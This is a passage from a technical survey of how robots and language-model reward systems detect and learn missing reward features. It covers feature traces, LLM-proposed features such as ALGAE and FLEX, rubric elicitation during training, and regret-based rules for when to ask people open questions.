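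The theoretical guarantees are limited. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, no mistakes in the answers and some further assumptions, the repaired reward leads to behaviour at least as good as the reference policy's. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is random. They also prove a limit on total regret, but only when the true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has, so the limit doesn't apply when a feature is missing. In the insulin task, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than usual eventually made its behaviour worse, which suggests that the reward still contained errors.

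### What each method demands

The methods ask for different things from the person, the robot's inputs and the data:

| Method | What the person has to do | What the inputs have to show | Data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Know the missing feature and make it decrease steadily | The feature, without too many redundant inputs | 10 traces per feature from each participant |
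| Environment edits | Know which object matters and move it | The position, type and relevant properties of each object | Traces from the researchers |
| Extra neural feature | Choose between trajectories | Whatever influences the choices | 100 comparisons per driver |
| Reward repair | Choose between trajectories | Whatever the proxy leaves out | 361 to 6,241 simulated comparisons per round |

Comparisons are the best option for someone who can tell that a movement is wrong but not why. However, nobody may be able to say what the robot has learned from them. For example, the extra feature for the car blended several aspects of driving, and a repaired reward contains a separate correction for every step. A feature taught with traces, by contrast, has a clear meaning and its own weight, so the person can check it and the robot can use it in other tasks.

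All four methods fail if the inputs don't contain the missing feature, and the robot may not detect the failure. Suppose someone uses traces to teach the robot how near it is to them, but its camera doesn't capture that person. The network can still put every state in the right order, because the arm's position changes along each trace. It can use distance from the person's chair in place of distance from the person, and this works until the person sits somewhere else.

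More traces from the same scene wouldn't reveal this problem, but traces with the person in several places would. The same arm position would then have a high value in one trace and a low value in another, and a network without the person's position as an input couldn't fit both. Someone teaching a feature should therefore vary the scene as well as the movement. To do that, they have to guess which parts of the scene the robot might confuse with the intended feature.

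## Using language models to propose missing features

Traces, environment edits and comparisons all rely on the person to reveal what is missing, but many missing features are easy to guess. Anyone who has seen coffee spilled on a desk can guess why a person lowers a mug, and a language model can often make the same guess from its training text. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such guesses to extend a robot's list of features. Its method, ALGAE, compares what the person did with what the robot would have done, and a language model (GPT-4o) names the difference.

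### From a contrast to a feature the robot can compute

The robot starts with a demonstration and an incomplete list of features. It fits weights to those features, plans the best trajectory under the resulting reward, and compares that trajectory with the demonstration. In the mug example, the person carries the mug low and the robot would carry it high. This difference appears in the raw record of the movement but not in the robot's features. For the simulated arm used by Peng and colleagues, the record has 21 time steps, each with 97 numbers describing the arm's joints and the objects around it.

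The robot gives the language model both records, a description of the task and the scene, and the features it already has. It prompts the model for one new feature that explains why the demonstration was better, then uses a second prompt to get code that calculates this feature from the raw record. The robot adds the feature to its list, refits all the weights to the demonstrations and plans again. The process ends if the new path is close enough to the demonstration. Otherwise, the robot runs another round comparing the new path with the demonstration, which can uncover a second missing feature.

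ALGAE doesn't ask the person to compare trajectories, but a robot that does could use the same step to make "high or low?" worth asking. The robot only needs to know that height might matter, not which height the person prefers. Suppose it adds height to its list and considers it equally likely that the person values the low path 1.0 more than the high path or 1.0 less. With β = 1, the question now gives 0.16 bits of information instead of none. The robot's estimated regret for choosing a height without asking rises from zero to 0.5.

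### Recovering one feature and two

To test ALGAE, Peng and colleagues removed a feature that mattered and measured how well the robot did afterwards, on a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. In three small grid mazes, where the robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or reach water, it scored 0.99 or 1.00 even after the goal or the objects had moved. The results for a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup to new goals were less impressive:

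| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists the features | Language model also sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Height above the table | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Distance to the person | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Random paths scored between 0.36 and 0.39 on these tasks. The last two columns show results for prompting alone, where the language model gets a description of the task but no contrast between two paths. For distance to the person, using the contrast did no better than having the model write the whole reward.

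Peng and colleagues also removed two features at once: water and a dinosaur in one of the mazes, and laptop distance and cup angle for the arm. ALGAE found the missing features one at a time, and the robot's reward improved with each round. Prompting alone has no second round, so its rewards did not change.

Peng and colleagues found many irrelevant features in the rewards produced by prompting alone. These mattered most on a real legged robot with an arm, which had to fetch a watering can, water a plant from the right height, and carry a wet rag without dripping on a textbook. The room was cluttered, and the language model included the robot's position relative to every object. ALGAE's advantage was larger there than in simulation. Irrelevant features can do harm when there are few demonstrations, and the robot had only three per task. If the rag happened to stay away from both an apple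 and the textbook, those demonstrations would not show which object the person was protecting.

However, ALGAE's task was easier than it would be in a home. For the arm, the scene description gave the positions of a person, a laptop and the tabletop, so three of the four missing features involved things already in the prompt.

The rule for stopping is a bigger problem. Peng and colleagues measured the distance between the robot's path and the demonstration using the true features, including those the robot lacked. A real robot doesn't have the full set. If it used its own features, the high and low paths would look identical and it would stop too early. If it used raw positions, it might never stop, because no two movements match exactly, and each extra round would add another irrelevant feature. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person should ideally judge whether the robot's behaviour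 is right, but then the person still has to notice the problem.

### Widening and removing features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from what a person says about the robot's behaviour. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model first adds distance to the laptop as a feature, then widens it to cover all electronic devices, and finally removes features that look irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The method, FLEX, still learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

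The paper compares FLEX with ALGAE on seven grid tasks. ALGAE scored 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.69 when it also had to widen one and remove another. FLEX scored at least 0.91 on every task, although the tasks were designed around its three operations. In tests with five corrections in a row, ALGAE did worse as irrelevant features accumulated. A third method, which started with an exhaustive list and had a language model cross out the irrelevant items, scored between 0.43 and 1.00 on the grid tasks and also got worse over the five corrections.

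Twelve people then used the methods to correct a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, for understanding what they meant and for avoiding unintended consequences. But the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance and showed participants the desired path, so the study didn't test whether FLEX could learn participants' own preferences.

### Finding new criteria while a language model trains

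The same problem arises when the system being trained is itself a language model and its reward comes from a rubric, as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Any quality the rubric leaves out is a missing feature.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers mention it and get full marks, but one adds an irrelevant detail about solubility in acid. The rubric can't be used to tell these answers apart, just as the robot can't tell the high path from the low one.

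Their method looks for such differences at every training step by pairing answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, usually eight pairs per prompt. A second language model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Merging duplicates leaves about eight new criteria to add to the rubric for that prompt. Like reward repair, the method relies on a contrast between two policies, not on what the learner is uncertain about.

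Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests, its win rate was 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone and 55.0% with the added criteria. Some of that gain may come from longer answers, because the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Extracting criteria from single answers instead of pairs gave an unadjusted win rate of 48.1%, so comparing answers seems to help here too.

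They also prove a limit on how far missing criteria can push training off course:

‖ideal update − actual update‖ ≤ S · (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

Here S measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The result assumes that the existing criteria have the right weights. Adding a true criterion lowers the limit but, by the same reasoning, adding a spurious one raises it. Suppose the missing criteria have a total weight of 4. Finding one with a weight of 3 reduces the sum to 1, but if the language model also adds four spurious criteria with a weight of 1 each, the sum rises to 5, which is worse than the original 4.

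The new criteria are not checked against human answers during this training. Rezaei and colleagues did, however, collect human grades for the original criteria, on 500 prompts from each of their two datasets, to see how well language models apply them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.811 on general prompts and 0.768 on expert ones.

Other methods change the rubric when it shows signs of no longer being useful. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion once every sampled answer satisfies it, since it no longer distinguishes between them. A language model looks for a remaining difference in quality among the same answers and writes a new criterion about it. On video scripts, the average score was 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. The best version wrote criteria that penalised flaws it had observed, and blind comparisons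 by people supported the gain.

Changing the criteria doesn't always help. *DR Tulu* (2025) also generates new criteria by contrasting answers during training, and these detected that a model had begun adding irrelevant code. But when Tian and colleagues adapted that method to video scripts, it scored 70.4, slightly below fixed rubrics. They point out that such methods can discard criteria that are still useful.

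Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train the model that writes the criteria alongside the one that writes the answers. The criteria-writing model earns a reward for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, cover different qualities and lead to better revisions. It also earns a reward for similarity to a rubric written beforehand, which they use as a measure of alignment with human preferences. They report consistent improvements over fixed rubrics, but the similarity reward could make the model less likely to propose a missing feature, because adding a criterion the original rubric left out would tend to make the new rubric less similar to it.

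### Whether people care about the new criterion

A language model can always find some difference between two answers, as it can between two robot paths, but working out whether the difference matters is hard.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, test each proposed criterion by checking whether an answer can be just as good without meeting it. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. One test is to edit a two-step answer until it breaks the rule, but this might leave only "29", with no justification, which makes the criterion look valuable. Yang and colleagues therefore also have a model write the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", and then edit that answer to meet it. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, they reject the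 criterion.

Language models make all these judgements, so a preference that the judge doesn't share could still fail the test. But comparing answers seems to work better than asking a model whether a criterion sounds sensible. Yang and colleagues added plausible but harmful criteria to standard rubrics and had two models pick the better rubric. The models were right in 15% to 72% of cases when they saw only the text of the rubrics, depending on the model and the benchmark. They were right in 65% to 91% when they compared answers written to fit each rubric.

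Human choices are a more direct check, as long as they aren't the choices that suggested the criterion. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests each criterion on the comparison it came from. On the first attempt, 87% pass, and the method discards fewer than 4% after up to five revisions. *CDRRM* (2026) filters its criteria in a similar way. Reusing the same comparison is a weak test for a missing feature. If a person chose route A because route B came too close to them, but A was also faster, "takes less time" would pass too.

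*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead looks for a short list of principles that explains a dataset of human comparisons. A language model proposes principles from some of the comparisons, and the method keeps those that predict people's choices well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) add a round of revision. They test each principle on up to 100 comparisons and discard it if it rarely applies or, in most of their experiments, if it predicts less than 55% of choices correctly. If it predicts between 55% and 65% correctly, a language model rewrites it using examples where it succeeded and failed. With the revised principles, a language model correctly predicted 65.5% of new human choices, compared with 64.5% before revision and 50% by guessing. The principles explain some of people's behaviour but leave much of it unexplained,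 and some of the unexplained part is probably noise.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find the differences between paired answers before naming them. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other for each pair. A small network called a sparse autoencoder describes these differences using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model names each feature based on five pairs in which it is strong. Another model then labels 300 other pairs using only the name, and the researchers keep the feature if the labels match its values significantly better than chance. Finally, they fit a model of people's choices, holding answer length constant, to see which features people reward.

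Across seven datasets, these features achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model did. In one dataset, people had also written explanations of their choices, which the method didn't use. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method also showed that users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against answers that refused a request, often when the other answer was unsafe. Movva and colleagues decided that a reward model shouldn't learn this preference, so they reversed the 1,000 votes where the feature was strongest and trained a new model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, without any clear loss elsewhere.

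The method can find only features that differ between the answers people saw. In one dataset, answers came from 21 models and varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In another, a single model wrote several answers intended to reflect diverse values, and these varied more in content.

The main methods differ in when they look for a criterion and in how they use human answers:

| Method | Trigger for a new criterion | Check against people's answers | Measured gain |
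|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues | A difference between two answers that the rubric doesn't cover | None during training | AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0% |
| Tian and colleagues | A criterion that every sampled answer satisfies | Blind comparisons of the final answers | 3.8 points out of 100 |
| Clifford and colleagues | A sample of human choices | Human choices that the method hasn't seen | One percentage point in predicting choices |
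| Movva and colleagues | A consistent difference within pairs of answers | Human choices and written explanations | Safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% after relabelling |

### Whether a knowledgeable model leaves anything missing

For common concerns, a language model with enough knowledge could largely solve the problem of missing features. It could list what people care about when someone carries coffee, including the laptop, the height of the mug and the risk of a spill, and ordinary questions could then determine the weights. The robot experiments above used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably name features more reliably and write better code.

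But some concerns depend on facts outside a language model's general knowledge. Suppose one corner of the table wobbles, so the person never carries a full mug over it. A language model might suggest "stability of the table", but someone would still need to tell the robot which corner wobbles. If the person demonstrates a path around that corner and a laptop is nearby, the model will probably suggest the laptop as the reason. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* likewise reports that FLEX fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

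The language model's prior helps the robot identify common concerns quickly, but it also makes the robot slow to accept unusual ones, even when the model proposes them. By Bayes' rule, if the model gives height a 25% chance of being the explanation, evidence that favours height by 3 to 1 raises that to 50%. If the wobbly corner starts at 0.1%, reaching 50% takes evidence that favours it by 999 to 1.

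There isn't much evidence yet on how well these methods capture individual preferences. *FaST* (2025) has a language model list features from a questionnaire and its possible answers, without using any user's choices, so everyone gets the same list. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) learns a new user's weights from a few comparisons once the features are fixed, but language models simulated the users in many of its experiments.

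Movva and colleagues used real people's choices. Most annotators in one of their datasets preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's own weight for this feature, from up to 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by at most 1.1%. The gain was small partly because they adjusted only one feature. They had found that feature in data from many people, and a concern unique to one person would be unlikely to appear among the 32 features.

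A longer list also takes more questions to narrow down. Suppose exactly five features matter to the person, and every set of five is equally likely. A list of ten features has 252 possible sets, so identifying the right one takes about 8 bits of information. A list of 100 has about 75 million, which takes about 26 bits. If each answer gave 0.22 bits, as "A or B?" did at the start of the mug example, the robot would need about 36 questions for the short list and 119 for the long one, before learning how much any feature mattered. A language model can shorten the search by ranking the features, but ranking helps least when the person's concerns are unusual.

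Asking people about the features directly also takes a lot of work. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) considers it infeasible to have people label every concept in every comparison, so it selects which labels to request.

A long list also makes it harder to detect that a feature is still missing. A robot with 100 features and unrestricted weights can fit any answers to 100 linearly independent comparisons, even if those answers depend on a feature that isn't on the list.

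Even a feature with the right name may not capture what the person cares about. When Clifford and colleagues gave different language models the same principle, the models' judgements of which answer it favoured matched only about 73% of the time. When a single model repeated the task, its judgements matched about 81% of the time. Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win in one dataset. This seems to be because sustainability was irrelevant to those questions, not because people opposed it. A model that learned a general dislike of sustainability from this data could avoid the subject even where it matters.

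Code can go wrong in a similar way. For the grid mazes, Peng and colleagues' prompt asks for the average distance when there are several objects of the same type. Suppose two stoves are 10 steps apart and the robot is on the straight line between them. Its average distance to the stoves is always 5, whether it is in the middle or touching one of them. The list now contains "distance to the stoves", but the robot still can't tell a safe position on that line from a dangerous one, so it again learns nothing from a question about the two. A feature trace could expose the mistake, because the value would stay at 5 while the person moved the robot from one stove to the middle.

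## Deciding when to ask what is missing

A robot that can learn new features still has to decide when to ask for one. People will get tired if it asks before every task, but if it never asks, it may repeat the same mistake for years. The robot can use regret to guide this decision when it knows that a feature exists and is unsure only about what the feature means.

### A feature with a name but no definition

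Someone who wants a "safe" car is using a feature that no catalogue lists. A parent may mean air bags and child restraints, while someone who likes to drive fast may mean good brakes and roll bars. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009), in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, study a system that knows a buyer cares about such a feature but doesn't know how the buyer defines it. The utility of an option x is:

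u(x; c) = r(x) + p·c(x)

Here r(x) is the value of the listed features, c(x) is 1 if the option fits the buyer's definition c and 0 if it doesn't, and p is a bonus for options that fit. The system knows r and p but is uncertain about c.

The system keeps the set V of all definitions that are consistent with the buyer's answers so far. For each option, it calculates the largest regret that any of these definitions could cause:

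MR(x) = the largest value of u(x′; c) − u(x; c) over all definitions c in V and all options x′

It then recommends the option with the smallest MR. This rule is called minimax regret.

In the mug example, suppose the person wants the robot to carry it "safely", and that this is worth 2 to them. The robot can measure the mug's height and its distance from the laptop. It considers three possible meanings of "safely": far from the laptop, low, or both.

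| Path | Reward without the bonus | Total if "safe" means wide | Total if it means low | Total if it means both | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and high | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Close and low | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wide and low | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Without asking, the robot would take the wide, low path, which has a regret of at most 1. It could also ask, "Is the wide, high path safe?" If the person says yes, "safe" must mean wide, and the wide, high path is best. If they say no, the wide, low path has a regret of at most 0.5. The question therefore at least halves the worst-case regret. Asking about the close, low path instead could leave it at 1.

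If the bonus were 0.5 instead of 2, the wide, high path would be at least as good as the others under every definition of "safe", so the robot could take it without learning what the word means.

Boutilier and colleagues choose questions by looking at the recommended option and the alternative that could outperform it by the most. That largest possible gap is the worst-case regret. They compared their method with halving, a standard method that tries to learn the whole definition, on simulated products with 30 yes-or-no attributes. When the bonus was 5% of the maximum reward, their method needed about 5 questions to reach a target reduction in regret, and halving needed nearly 30. When the bonus was 50%, their method needed about 25 and halving needed over 60. In one set of simulations, starting with a single example of a safe product reduced the initial worst-case regret from over 35 to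 15, and halving then needed only 10 questions to reach zero. A robot could likewise begin by asking the person to show it one safe path.

### When the weights are uncertain too

Usually the system doesn't know the weights either. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, therefore take the worst case over both the definition and the weights w, which now include the bonus:

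MR(x) = the largest value of u(x′; w, c) − u(x; w, c) over all w in W, c in V and options x′

W is the set of weights consistent with the answers so far. The system can ask which of two products the person prefers, or whether a particular product is safe.

A preference for x over y may now come from the listed features or from x being safe, so what the system infers about the weights depends on the definition of safe. If x is safe and y is unsafe under a definition, the answer implies only that x is better once it gets the bonus. If both are safe or neither is, x must be better on the listed features alone. In the three-route example, the robot had only one explanation for the person's preference for A over B, and it learned the wrong laptop weight. This system keeps both explanations until another answer rules one out.

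The system chooses the type of question by splitting the regret of its current recommendation into a part from the listed features and a part from the undefined one, then asking about whichever is larger. In simulations with 20 attributes, this halved the worst-case regret after about 12 questions. The real regret fell faster, to roughly 3% of its initial value after 10 questions, and the system found the best product after about 35 questions on average. It did better than a method that calculates the best single next question, and took half a second per question instead of 60 seconds. Progress was slower with more complicated definitions. When they could involve ten attributes instead of five, 100 questions reduced the worst-case regret to about a sixth of its initial value.

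All of this assumes that the person's feature can be defined from attributes the system already measures. Boutilier and colleagues exclude features that can't, such as a car's looks. The system also has to know that the feature exists and roughly how much it could be worth. If "safe" depends on whether the mug has a lid and the robot can't detect lids, the person may call the same path safe one day and unsafe the next. The robot could tell that something was wrong, because no definition in V would fit both answers, but it couldn't use regret to value a question about lids.

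### Asking why when no weights fit

Some systems use such a contradiction as the signal to ask an open question. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) describes a system that proposes something, such as a travel itinerary, and lets the user improve it slightly. After each improvement, the system checks whether any list of weights w could explain all the improvements so far:

w·(φ(improved version) − φ(proposal)) > 0 for every pair

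If no such w exists, the system asks why the improved version is better. The user can give any reason, and the system adds it as a new feature with a weight of zero. The next update can then change that weight.

In the mug example, suppose the person lowers the robot's path without changing any modelled feature. The difference in features is zero, so no w can satisfy the condition, and the robot immediately asks why. In the three-route example, it would also ask once the person had answered "A over B" and "C over A". The statistical tests of the person's answers took longer because they allowed for mistakes.

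The simulations compared this rule with asking why at random. Users cared about 50 features, of which the system initially knew two. Asking why after every improvement gave the lowest loss. The rule gave the second lowest, ahead of asking 75% of the time, and needed fewer open questions than either. Its median loss reached zero after 41 rounds, by which time it had learned roughly 30 features. A system that knew all 50 from the start took 11 rounds, while one that knew a fixed 80% of them never reached zero. On a trip-planning task, the rule eventually matched a system that knew 60% of the features, though it had learned only around 20 features and the other system knew around 75.

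The paper also proves a limit on the average regret after T rounds:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) · (sum over rounds of ξₜ + ηₜ)

R limits the length of the feature lists, w* is the user's true weights, and α measures how much of the possible improvement the user makes in a round. ξₜ allows for rounds in which the user improves less than that. The important term is ηₜ, the part of the improvement that comes from features the system lacks. More rounds shrink the first term but not the average of ηₜ, which falls only if the system learns the right features. The system can't calculate ηₜ in advance because ηₜ depends on the weights of the missing features. Teaching risk has the same problem.

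The rule's main weakness is noise. One mistaken answer can make the condition impossible to satisfy, and the system might then ask why in every round. This didn't happen in the simulations, even though they included some noise. An alternative rule that estimated whether a contradiction came from noise or from a missing feature did no better.

### Asking an expert about unexplained rewards

An agent can also detect a gap if it receives rewards that its model can't explain. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, study an agent that begins without knowing some of the variables that describe its situation, some of the actions it can take, or some of the variables that affect its reward. It can't observe a variable until it learns that the variable exists. An expert helps in three ways:

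- **Better actions.** If the agent is doing badly enough, the expert tells it that another action would have been better in the last step. The agent may never have heard of this action.
- **Conflicting advice.** The expert may recommend different actions in two situations that look the same to the agent. The agent then asks for a variable that differed between them.
- **Unexplained rewards.** If no function of the variables it thinks matter fits the rewards it has received, the agent asks for another variable that affects the reward.

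The expert names one variable at a time. The agent adds each variable to its model and keeps most of what it had already learned. This made learning faster than starting again.

In one experiment, a robot had to buy coffee and take it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. At first it knew only how to move and whether the owner had coffee, but it discovered what else it needed and learned the best behaviour. With a more tolerant expert, the robot typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because staying dry added little to the reward. The second experiment was a factory task with 14 variables, 14 actions and about 774,000 combinations of situation and action. The agent started with one variable and four actions, and again learned the best behaviour.

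Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to or below the level the expert tolerates. The theorem assumes that every variable changes the best action in at least one situation, and that the expert knows the whole problem, always tells the truth and cooperates. This expert knows the agent's real regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible performance, but a robot in someone's home does not. The expert can therefore use the real regret to decide when the loss justifies an interruption.

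The agent also receives its true reward, without noise, after each step. In the three-route example, such an agent would get −6 for route B and −2 for route C, and would know from these two numbers that something was missing. A robot that learns from comparisons gets neither number. If people rated each delivery instead, a change of mood could make the robot wrongly conclude that something was missing. The agent must also try both routes to see the conflict. It is likely to do so in these experiments because it acts at random 10% of the time, but few people would want a robot carrying hot coffee to act at random.

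Finally, this agent can start observing a variable once it learns the variable's name, whereas a robot that hears "height" may still need feature traces or code to measure it.

### How long to keep looking

An agent may never discover what it is missing, even if it can ask unlimited questions. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) works out when an agent that is unaware of some actions can still learn to act almost as well as possible. The agent has an "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new action. D(1, t) is the probability that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds if one action remains undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed.

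What matters is the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … If it is infinite, the agent can learn to act nearly optimally, although this may take an extremely long time. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. These examples show the difference:

| Chance of success on attempt t | First attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of discovery |
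|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 50% | 19 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 25% | Never enough |

In the last row, the agent's chance of finding the action stays below 50% however long it tries. Its first attempt is five times as likely to succeed as in the first row, but the chance of success falls too quickly over later attempts.

An open question, such as "Is there anything else that matters to you here?", is the equivalent of exploring when a feature is missing. The result suggests that repeating the question helps only if people keep thinking of new things. Someone who has already said everything that comes to mind may be closer to the last row of the table than the first.

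Other parts of the result don't carry over. An agent that lacks an action can still learn how good its known actions are, but a robot that lacks a feature may be wrong about every path it knows. Halpern and colleagues judge the agent by its average reward over an unlimited time, so the reward lost to exploring eventually becomes negligible. A robot with only ten mugs to carry can't ignore the reward it loses by asking questions. The agent is also given D at the start, whereas the robot would have to estimate it.

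### What an open question is worth

Leaving aside the work of teaching the robot a new feature, an open question is worth asking if:

(chance that a feature is missing) × (chance that the person names it) × (loss per task) × (number of tasks) > cost of asking

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a feature is missing and a 50% chance that the person would name it if asked. The loss per task is 4, as it was when the robot took route B instead of C, and ten tasks remain. The expected gain from asking is 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 × 10 = 1, so the robot should ask if the question reduces the person's reward by less than 1 unit.

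The robot may know how many tasks remain, but it can't get the other three numbers from its current hypotheses, because they all leave out the missing feature. Reasonable guesses for these numbers can lead to opposite decisions. If the chance of a missing feature is between 1% and 20% and the loss is between 0.5 and 4, the expected gain ranges from 0.025 to 4.

Precise estimates matter less when the robot will do the same job for a long time. A robot that carries a mug twice a day for a year does 730 tasks. With the same loss and the same chance that the person names the feature, a question with a penalty of 1 is worth asking if the chance of a missing feature is above about 0.07%. But the calculation should count only the tasks the robot would do before the person corrected it without being asked. If the person would complain after three trips, the gain in the original example falls from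 1 to 0.3.

The person may also have to teach the feature after naming it. If this subtracts another 10 units, the gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 0.75. The robot may also need to ask more questions to learn how the feature trades off against the others. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) separates these two benefits. In its example, a decision-maker can prepare for either of two equally likely situations. Preparing for only one yields 2 if it occurs and nothing otherwise.

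Someone who is unaware of the second situation gets 1 on average, and someone who knows in advance which situation will occur gets 2, so the total gain is 1. If the two preparations don't compete for resources, becoming aware of the second situation provides the whole gain. If every unit spent on one preparation is lost to the other, awareness alone adds nothing, and the decision-maker needs to know which situation will occur.

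Something similar may apply to the mug. If the robot can lower it without giving up anything else, it only needs to learn that the person prefers a low path. If a low path brings the mug closer to the laptop, the robot also has to ask how much the person cares about the mug's height compared with its distance from the laptop. But Quiggin calculates these values from the viewpoint of someone who knows about the second situation. Someone unaware of it expects to get 2 and sees nothing to gain by asking.

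The order of the questions matters too. In the three-route example, the estimated regret at the start was 0.25 per task, so the ordinary question about the laptop seems to be worth 2.5 over ten tasks, compared with 1 for the open question. A robot that compared the two would ask about the laptop first, but if it asked "A or B?", it would learn the wrong laptop weight. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for an agent that is unaware of something. This is a reason to ask the open question early, even when an ordinary question appears to be worth more.

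### Estimating the chance of a useful answer

The simplest way to estimate the first two numbers is to ask many people and count how often they name something new. The share who do estimates the chance that a feature is missing multiplied by the chance that the person names it, so the robot doesn't need to estimate the two separately. If 5 out of 200 previous users named a feature the robot lacked, the estimate is 2.5%, the same as in the illustration. With so few discoveries, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, which puts the expected gain between about 0.3 and 2.3.

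The rate at which past users named missing features can be too high or too low for future users. Once designers add the features that people name, the next users should have less to report. But if a robot moves from offices to homes, its new users may have concerns that no office worker had. Even if none of 60 users named anything new, the true rate could be almost 5%.

The count also leaves out features that people care about but don't mention. In three experiments reported in *Generating Objectives*, participants listed their objectives for important decisions and later picked out the objectives relevant to them. They had left out nearly half of the relevant objectives, and they considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. The 50% in the illustration is therefore plausible, although a person watching a robot wave coffee over their laptop has a stronger reminder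 than someone making a list.

The wording of the question can help people notice what is missing. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people named more objectives when they saw category names, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. The quality of the objectives didn't suffer. A robot could therefore say that people often forget something important, and mention broad categories such as noise, safety and other people in the room. A language model could suggest the categories, although categories might also distract people from an unusual concern.

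### Using signs of misfit

The robot can learn from past users only how often a feature is missing on average. Testing whether its model fits this person's behaviour can show when the chance is higher than that average. If the evidence favours a missing feature by 22 to 1, an initial chance of 5% rises to 54%. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected gain from the open question rises from 1 to almost 11.

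The same answers can help estimate the loss. Suppose the person chooses C over B 98% of the time, although the two routes match on every modelled feature. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that C is worth about 4 more than B. But measuring this gap accurately takes many repeated questions, because a gap of 7 would only raise that rate to 99.9%. The robot must also know β from another source.

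A robot that waits for signs of misfit before asking can miss a feature that has never varied in front of the person. Misfit is a good reason to ask sooner, but a robot that sees none may still need to ask.

### Asking on a schedule

A fixed schedule doesn't depend on such signs. The robot might ask one open question at the start and another after every 50 tasks, or whenever it encounters a new person, room or object. How often it should ask again depends on what it learns from silence.

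In the illustration, if the person names nothing when first asked, the chance of a missing feature falls from 5% to 2.6%, and a second question is worth 0.51. If they name nothing again, a third is worth 0.26. If each question carries a penalty of 0.4, the robot should ask twice and then stop. These values assume that the person is as likely to think of the feature the second time as the first. If they are less likely to, the second question is worth less, unless the robot changes the wording or shows them something new.

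In *Coactive Critiquing*'s simulations, asking every time produced the lowest loss. The simulated users had 48 features to reveal, so asking an open question nearly always revealed something useful. A robot that already has most of the important features would gain far less from asking as often.

### Acting cautiously instead of asking

The robot could also choose behaviour that would do little harm if a feature were missing. It used minimax regret in this way when the meaning of "safe" was uncertain. Because it knew the three possible definitions, it could choose the wide, low path, which was acceptable under all of them.

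Without any such limits, minimax regret does not make the robot usefully cautious. Without the safety bonus, the three paths in that example have modelled rewards of 3, 2.5 and 2. If an unknown feature could add 4 to the value of any path, the worst case is that it adds 4 to an alternative and nothing to the path the robot takes. The largest possible regrets are then 3.5, 4.5 and 5, so the robot takes the path with a modelled reward of 3, as it would have without considering a missing feature.

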